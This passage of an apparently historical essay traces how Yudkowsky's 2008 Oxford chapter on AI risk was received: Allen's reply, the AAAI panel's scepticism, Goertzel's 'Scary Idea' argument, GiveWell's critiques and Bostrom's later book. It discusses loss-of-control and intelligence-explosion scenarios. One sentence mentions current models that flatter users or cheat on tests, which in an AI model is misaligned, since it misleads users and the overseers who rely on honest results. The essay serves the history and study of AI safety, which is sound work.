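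Yudkowsky evidently kept the first half of the chapter, up to the ways in which well-meaning builders could fail, and dropped the second half, on sudden improvement, computing power and strategy. The text ends with the warning about "do what I mean". The notes and references include the sources for his argument about human and non-human minds, and the footnotes on the tank story and Hibbard's objections. Good, Vinge and the history of the first nuclear reactor are missing from the references.

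The editors printed a reply by Colin Allen after the text. Allen worked on machine ethics and had co-written *Moral Machines* (2009), a book about teaching robots right from wrong. In 2008, Yudkowsky had quoted a remark about HAL that Allen co-wrote.

Allen takes the chapter's message to be that people should be neither terrified of superhuman AI nor naive about how hard it would be to make it nice. He doesn't dispute Yudkowsky's warnings against choosing the wrong target and against assuming that a system will work in untested conditions. But he compares them to a stockbroker's advice to "buy low, sell high", which is correct but useless. He had heard the tank story more than 25 years earlier, and if its lesson was not to rely on backpropagation, he thought that was "hardly news".

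Allen also calls "facile" Yudkowsky's remark that programmers need only the mathematics of Bayesian probability, the rules for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, to build an AI that discovers the orbits of the planets. He asks whether the same mathematics could discover a nice AI and, if not, why not. Yudkowsky does have an answer, which is that observations can correct an AI's beliefs but not its goals. But Allen is right about the orbits, because someone who knows the rules of probability is still a long way from having a program that can apply them to observations of the planets.

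Allen's main objection is to Yudkowsky's description of engineers as choosing a design with the help of a rigorous theory and then building it. He replies that engineers, like evolution, modify what they already have. They choose a platform to start from, adapt things that people made for other purposes, and repeatedly test and refine the result, with no guarantee that it will be the best possible. So he wants to know where someone hoping to program a Friendly AI should begin. Books and articles published since 2004 had proposed specific designs for well-behaved machines, and he would have liked Yudkowsky to say whether any were on the right track.

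The complaint about dates is accurate. Nothing in the reprint's references is later than 2004, and Yudkowsky still lists a collection as forthcoming that Springer had published in 2007. Allen had a personal interest in the complaint because he was an author of some of the neglected work. Still, Yudkowsky could have chosen one of the proposed designs and shown how it would fail, which would have been more useful than another account of the tanks.

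Allen also objects that when Yudkowsky asks readers to "flash forward" to a time when the AI is superhuman, he takes them straight to science fiction with no clue as to how it happened. This criticism is fair to the reprint but less fair to the 2008 chapter, which went on to discuss sudden improvement. Yudkowsky cut that discussion from the reprint, though it was the nearest thing he had to an answer. Even the full chapter doesn't give the kind of answer Allen wanted, because it doesn't describe what engineers would build first and what they would build next.

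Allen thinks the risks depend on the route. An AI that reasons from explicit rules would probably fail in different ways from one whose behaviour emerges from many small processes. A superhuman AI that grew out of self-driving cars might pose different dangers from one that grew out of military robots. The editors wanted to turn the idea of the singularity into a testable claim, and Allen had hoped for more help with that.

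This has turned out to be his best point. The leading systems are neural networks trained on human writing, and researchers now spend much of their time on problems specific to that method, such as models that flatter users or cheat on tests. Nobody could have worked on those problems in detail without knowing how AI would be built. But Allen was as mistaken as Yudkowsky about backpropagation. According to Burden, machine learning changed completely in 2012, the year of the reply, when better hardware let researchers use backpropagation to train much larger neural networks.

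### Five responses compared

The table shows why five sets of authors referred to Yudkowsky's text. Allen responds to the reprint, and the others respond to the 2008 chapter.

| Year | Authors | Field | Tie to the Singularity Institute or FHI | What they wanted it for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Russell and Norvig | AI | No post, but Norvig spoke at the institute's 2007 conference | To report the view that friendliness must be designed in from the start |
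| 2012 | Bostrom | Philosophy | Founder of FHI | An example of people giving human motives to non-humans |
| 2012 | Allen | Philosophy and machine ethics | None | To criticise it for lack of practical advice |
| 2018 | Turchin and Denkenberger | Risk research | None, but Denkenberger belonged to an institute that Seth Baum had co-founded | A baseline account of how AI will develop |
| 2024 | Cappelen and colleagues | Philosophy | None | Further reading on aligning AI with human goals |

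Four of the five came from outside the two institutes, though Norvig and Denkenberger had some contact with people who already took the subject seriously. Only Allen argued with the text at length, in a book whose editors had set aside space for a reply. Russell and Norvig changed the proposal while summarising it, and Turchin and Denkenberger built a longer list of dangers on it. None of the four who cited the 2008 chapter tested its central claim that an AI might improve suddenly, although Turchin and Denkenberger started their own work from that claim.

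## Did publication by Oxford make AI risk academically respectable?

Academic respectability can mean that scholars are able to cite work on a subject without embarrassment, that people outside the author's own circle take it up, or that universities and funders pay people to study it. A subject can have one of these without the others, so Oxford's name could have made Yudkowsky's chapter easy to cite without persuading AI researchers or attracting any funding.

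### What Oxford checked

A journal usually sends each article to two or three specialists, who can advise the editor to reject it. With an edited book at a university press, the book's editors choose the authors, read the chapters and ask for changes. The press asks a few outside scholars whether the book as a whole is worth publishing, often based on a proposal and some sample chapters. At Oxford, a committee of the university's academics, called the Delegates, then has to approve it. Few people could judge every chapter of a book that covers topics from supervolcanoes to totalitarian government, so a referee might well have known little about AI.

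Bostrom and Ćirković's website advertises the book as "a mine of peer-reviewed information", but the phrase comes from a review in *Nature*, not from Oxford or the editors. A reviewer would not normally know how a publisher had refereed each chapter. The phrase may only mean that the contributors drew on peer-reviewed research, and there was plenty of that on asteroids but very little on the dangers of AI.

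Oxford and the editors do not seem to have published any account of how they refereed the AI chapter. The scrutiny on record was informal and consisted of Shalizi's reading of the draft, the comments Yudkowsky acknowledged and the editors' request that he quote named people. That request improved the chapter by letting readers look up what Hibbard had proposed. But there is no record of an AI specialist unconnected to Yudkowsky having the power to reject the chapter.

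### A text to cite

Publication by Oxford helped Yudkowsky most clearly by giving scholars a chapter of his to cite from an independent publisher. His own institute had issued his earlier papers on Friendly AI, which no independent publisher had accepted. The 2008 book also had chapters by a Nobel laureate and a federal judge.

Academics had few other works on AI risk to choose from. The Future of Humanity Institute's reading list on the book's website includes four works under artificial intelligence, and Yudkowsky's chapter is the only one from a university press. The others are a 1998 journal article by Bostrom, a magazine version of Vinge's essay on the Singularity, and a 2007 paper by Omohundro.

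The book also coincided with a softer tone from one senior scientist. In 2003 Rees had placed Vinge and the futurist Ray Kurzweil "at the very edge (or even beyond) the visionary fringe", as Burden recalls, and had compared belief in a coming singularity to belief in the Rapture, when some Christians expect to rise to heaven. Five years later he wrote the foreword to this book, which included a chapter on the intelligence explosion. His two sentences on AI suggest he was still unconvinced, but he was willing to have his name on the cover.

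In 2014, Cambridge University Press published *The Cambridge Handbook of Artificial Intelligence*, whose editors, the philosophers Keith Frankish and William Ramsey, gave the chapter on ethics to Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Students use a handbook to learn the outline of a subject, so its editors normally choose authors whom other academics will accept. This is good evidence that Yudkowsky's reputation had risen, but it is hard to say how much the Oxford chapter contributed. Bostrom was an Oxford philosopher with a long list of publications, and the editors may mainly have wanted him. The handbook chapter also covered unfair decisions by ordinary software and whether machines could have moral rights, which were easier subjects for a handbook than human extinction.

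Publishing a work doesn't mean the publisher agrees with it. Springer's collection *Singularity Hypotheses* contains both the shortened version of Yudkowsky's chapter and *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs* (Horvitz and Selman 2012), a report by a panel of AI researchers who mostly disbelieved in an intelligence explosion.

### The AI researchers' panel

In 2008 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main American scholarly society, set up a panel to address "the myths and potential realities of anxieties about long-term futures", according to AAAI's page about the panel. Its report is the best record of what leading AI researchers thought just after Oxford published the book. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then AAAI's president, and Bart Selman of Cornell University led the panel. The members included Margaret Boden, Tom Dietterich and Barbara Grosz,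 all well known in the field.

After months of email and telephone calls, the panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California. The organisers liked the association with the 1975 meeting there, where biologists had discussed the safety of genetic engineering. But Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, warn against taking the comparison far. The biologists had faced rapid progress and had paused some of their experiments, while AI scientists called their own progress rather disappointing.

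One of the panel's three groups discussed the intelligence explosion. Horvitz and Selman report "overall skepticism" about it, about a coming singularity and about any large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems. The group recommended explaining to the public how unlikely such outcomes were and why scientists were comfortable. Yudkowsky had complained that AI researchers did not see Friendly AI as part of their problem, and most of these researchers evidently still didn't.

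The panel was not entirely dismissive. Its members agreed that research into understanding and verifying how complex systems behave was valuable, and some wanted to define "intelligence explosion" properly and study different versions of it. A second group discussed criminals and hostile governments using AI, for example in malicious software that learns about its victims over a long period. The panel was ahead of the Oxford book on that danger, as the book had no chapter on it.

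Horvitz and Selman mention neither Yudkowsky nor the Oxford book. They use Kurzweil to represent hopes of utopia, and popular novels and films to represent fears of catastrophe. The panel had reviewed earlier writing on the intelligence explosion, so some members may have read the chapter, but the chairs did not think it needed an answer in print. Other people also confused Yudkowsky's ideas with Kurzweil's. The interviewer in Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* said that his first conversation with Yudkowsky, in 2008, went badly because he assumed that Yudkowsky was a disciple of Kurzweil.

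Selman later said that in 2008 and 2009 the panel felt the warnings, which had come from outside AI, were "too alarmist", according to slides from his talk quoted in *Intelligence Explosion*. Publication by Oxford placed Yudkowsky among philosophers and risk analysts but could not make him an insider in AI, and the people he most wanted to reach went to AI conferences.

### Colleagues and friends

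The computer scientist Scott Aaronson remembers the period in the same way in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 blog post about the book of that name. Around 2008 he went along with most of his colleagues, who thought the worry "comically premature" even if the danger was possible in theory. This is one person's memory after seventeen years, and he doesn't mention the Oxford chapter. But he has no reason to exaggerate, since he says he wishes he had changed his mind sooner.

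In a comment under the post, Aaronson adds that he used to ask Yudkowsky's followers what they wanted him to do, even if they were right, and that he still thinks the question was fair. Beyond its call for a decade of training, the chapter contained no suggestions for a working computer scientist who accepted its arguments.

Some of the strongest criticism came from Goertzel, who had commented on the chapter in draft and for a time held the title of director of research at the Singularity Institute, which had helped to fund his AI project. In an October 2010 essay, reposted by the technology think tank IEET, he said he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject and had "not yet seen a clear logical argument" for what he called the institute's Scary Idea, the claim that anyone who builds an advanced AGI without something like a proof of its safety will very probably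 end the human race.

Goertzel therefore put the argument together himself. Its first step was that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly. Next, human values are complex and fragile, so an AI with roughly human values might drift away from them. Finally, an AGI above a certain level would fairly probably improve itself very fast, and would then probably end up with no respect for human life unless someone had proved its design friendly. Goertzel found the first step fairly plausible but doubted the others. He thought human values were robust, since they have changed throughout history, and he expected progress towards a self-improving AGI to be gradual.

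Goertzel's version of the second step differs slightly from Yudkowsky's, because Yudkowsky worried more that builders would fail to put the right values in at the start. But Goertzel's complaint about clarity was reasonable. The chapter contains most of this material, but it is spread over half a dozen sections, and Yudkowsky never sets it out as premises and a conclusion. Goertzel agreed that AGI could wipe out humanity in the worst case, and disputed only that this was likely. Two years after Oxford had published the book, he was glad that belief in the Scary Idea was still confined to "a rather small subset of the futurist community".

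### Posts and money

Oxford already paid a few people to study these risks before 2008. Global catastrophic risks was one of four research programmes at the Future of Humanity Institute, part of the Faculty of Philosophy and the university's James Martin 21st Century School. The book came out of that programme, so it can't have been the reason the programme existed. Baum wrote in his 2009 review that one could see global catastrophic risk "emerging as its own field of study", but he found that AI was one of the two topics with the weakest institutional support.

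The Singularity Institute's finances show that little changed at first. A blog post published by the charity evaluator GiveWell (2010) argued that the risks of AI deserved serious discussion and that "it's a shame that many laugh off such discussion", but its writer did not think the institute was a good place to donate. Holden Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-founder, then interviewed the institute's staff. According to the notes in Karnofsky (2011), the institute spent about $500,000 a year and had raised between $500,000 and $700,000 in the previous year, including $250,000 from the investor Peter Thiel. None of the income the staff described came from a university or a research council.

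The institute's staff told Karnofsky that two colleagues were trying to get the group's ideas into academic publications "to improve our prestige", so they evidently did not think one Oxford chapter was enough. Karnofsky agreed with them that unfriendly AI was an existential risk, but observed that the more famous people who ought to know about it mostly ignored the institute's arguments. Its publications were in philosophy, which he thought "of questionable relevance", and he would have been more impressed by patents or a successful product, such as speech recognition software. The staff replied that publishing useful knowledge about AGI might help somebody else build a dangerous one first. This was a sensible reason for secrecy if they believed it, but it left outsiders with no way to judge their technical ability.

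Their best answer was Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. By their account, he had spent several days around San Francisco looking for anyone with a good rebuttal of their ideas, found nobody, and became a donor. In GiveWell's (2011) notes of a separate conversation, Tallinn quoted a Google developer, Moshe Looks, who had told a conference in Oxford that AI developers "really should listen to what Eliezer Yudkowsky says". The arguments could therefore win over technically able people, but Looks's praise was reported second-hand by a supporter, and Tallinn had tested the ideas by talking to people.

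Karnofsky published a longer assessment in May 2012. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Holden Karnofsky*, it became the most popular article ever on Less Wrong, the site Yudkowsky had founded. In *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute critique*, under the heading "Lack of impressive endorsements", he reasoned that if the institute was arguing well, claims with such high stakes should have attracted better endorsements. People usually mentioned Thiel and Kurzweil to him, but he had found no statement from either that agreed with the institute's specific views. After watching both men speak, he thought they disagreed with it. He also criticised its low output of publications and mentioned a 2009 theft of 118,803 dollars, more than a fifth of that year's budget.

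Luke Muehlhauser, who had recently taken over the institute, largely conceded the point. He wrote under the original post, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, that the objections were either correct or ones the institute had failed to answer clearly in writing. He added that when he telephoned its official advisers, most were surprised because nobody from the institute had asked them for advice before.

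A charity can be badly run and still be right about AI, so the assessment counts more against the institute than against the idea. Karnofsky's reasoning about endorsements also has a weakness, since famous people may ignore a good argument just because nobody they respect is discussing it. His later views suggest that the institute was the smaller part of the problem. By 2016 he was writing about AI risk as an opportunity for philanthropists, in an article that Burden cites.

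Universities also came to the subject in ways that had little to do with the chapter. In 2012 Rees, Tallinn and the Cambridge philosopher Huw Price founded a centre at Cambridge to study existential risk. When Price wrote about the subject in *The New York Times*, Dechter replied the same day on a machine-learning blog, in *Is AI scary?* (2013), that he was "not remotely worried". He had spent months trying to build an AI and knew how hard it was.

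Stanford's study of AI grew out of the sceptical AAAI panel. Horvitz thought the panel's questions should be studied permanently, and he proposed a project that would last a hundred years and report every five. Stanford accepted in June 2014. His framing paper, *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz 2014), lists eighteen topics, from privacy to neuroscience. Loss of control is one of them, and he asks what research would help people understand an "intelligence explosion". He thinks such anxieties need attention "even if they are unwarranted", and he expects that slow adoption of useful AI will go on doing more harm than the dangers people worry about. Horvitz thus brought Yudkowsky's subject to Stanford while doubting the danger, and his paper mentions neither Yudkowsky nor the Oxford book.

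### Other explanations

In 2010, Chalmers published a paper on the singularity that gave philosophers a more convenient starting point than Yudkowsky's chapter. It argued in numbered premises that, unless something prevents it, there will be AI (a machine of human-level intelligence), AI will lead to AI+ (one more intelligent than any person), and AI+ will lead to AI++ (one as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse). Critics could accept one premise and attack another, which was hard to do with the chapter.

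Chalmers's reputation did not protect him from criticism either. Rationally Speaking (2009), a philosophy blog, reports that "few people were impressed" by a talk in which he presented the argument. The blogger's main complaint was that Chalmers would not define his terms. But the published paper, *The singularity*, drew many replies from other academics. The Australian National University's record of the paper lists 427 citations and credits it with encouraging philosophers of mind to take the subject more seriously. The university is describing its own researcher's work, so its assessment is not neutral, but the citations are real.

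Two years after the Oxford book came out, Chalmers wrote that the discussion after Good had taken place mostly outside academia, on internet forums, in popular books and at workshops that the Singularity Institute organised. He would have had less reason to say this if the 2008 chapter had made the subject respectable among philosophers.

*Superintelligence* is the best comparison, because Oxford University Press published it too. The two works share many ideas, but *Superintelligence* has had far more citations and public attention. Burden reports that Bill Gates and Elon Musk praised it, and suggests that the publicity may have contributed to the growth in research and funding that followed. The difference can't be due to the publisher. Bostrom had a whole book in which to answer objections, he held an Oxford post, and he published in 2014, when neural networks had begun to do things that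 researchers had not expected.

Even Bostrom's book did not end the ridicule. WGBH's *The Ethics of the Singularity* (2015) named him as the leader of the discussion, called the idea a fantasy, and argued that nobody had yet made anything as intelligent as an amoeba. But academic critics now had specific targets. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2022) argues that the idea depends on implausible assumptions about growth, and treats Chalmers and Bostrom as the idea's leading philosophical defenders.

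Among AI researchers, progress in AI itself probably mattered most. Selman reports in his slides that a good fraction of them had changed their minds within five years of the panel. He attributes this mainly to machines finally beginning to see and hear. Older planning and reasoning methods relied on people to describe the surroundings, and neural networks could now do this. He also cites unprecedented commercial investment. Aaronson credits AI's current abilities and the "superb writing" in Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book.

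Selman also refers to "Friendly AI by design" and puts Russell's name after it. Russell co-wrote the standard AI textbook, so he could recommend the idea to AI researchers in a way that Yudkowsky could not.

Later historians of the subject have given the chapter a small role. Burden and his co-authors treat Yudkowsky and Bostrom as the two main figures of the period when the arguments became more rigorous, but they rely on papers issued by Yudkowsky's institute rather than the chapter. This is natural, because those papers contain his proposals, while the chapter mostly summarises the problem. Yudkowsky could therefore become a founding figure in an academic history on the basis of texts that no academic publisher had issued.

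Yudkowsky's ideas reached scholars through Bostrom, but that influence did not depend on Oxford publishing them, because Bostrom would have read the arguments wherever they appeared.

### A small circle

Some critics think the field gained its authority too easily, through a few people publishing, citing and funding one another. Bostrom and Hanson were both involved in the book and in the Oxford institute behind it. Tallinn supported Yudkowsky's institute and the Cambridge centre he co-founded with Rees, who wrote the book's foreword.

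Karnofsky suspected that the Singularity Institute was too inclined to favor people who shared its preconceptions, both in hiring and in deciding whose criticism to take seriously. In 2021 Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who had worked at the Oxford and Cambridge institutes, criticized existential risk research more broadly. They argued that its most influential approach relied on moral views that most people do not share, and that the field needed more diverse members and more democratic ways of choosing its policies.

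Defenders can reply that new subjects usually begin this way. When only a few dozen people study something, they will meet at the same conferences and review one another's papers, and friendship among an argument's supporters doesn't make it less sound. People in this circle also disagreed in public. Hanson spent weeks arguing against Yudkowsky's account of sudden improvement, Goertzel listed Hanson and Bostrom among those who rejected the Scary Idea, and Thorstad wrote his critique of the singularity hypothesis at an Oxford institute.

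These replies work better for the arguments than for the endorsements. If five scholars recommend an idea they all learned from the same friend, a newcomer has little more evidence than if only one had recommended it. Oxford's name had a similar weakness in 2008, because the editor who vouched for the chapter already took its subject seriously. Selman's and Aaronson's views are better evidence, because neither needed the circle's approval and both were doubtful at first.
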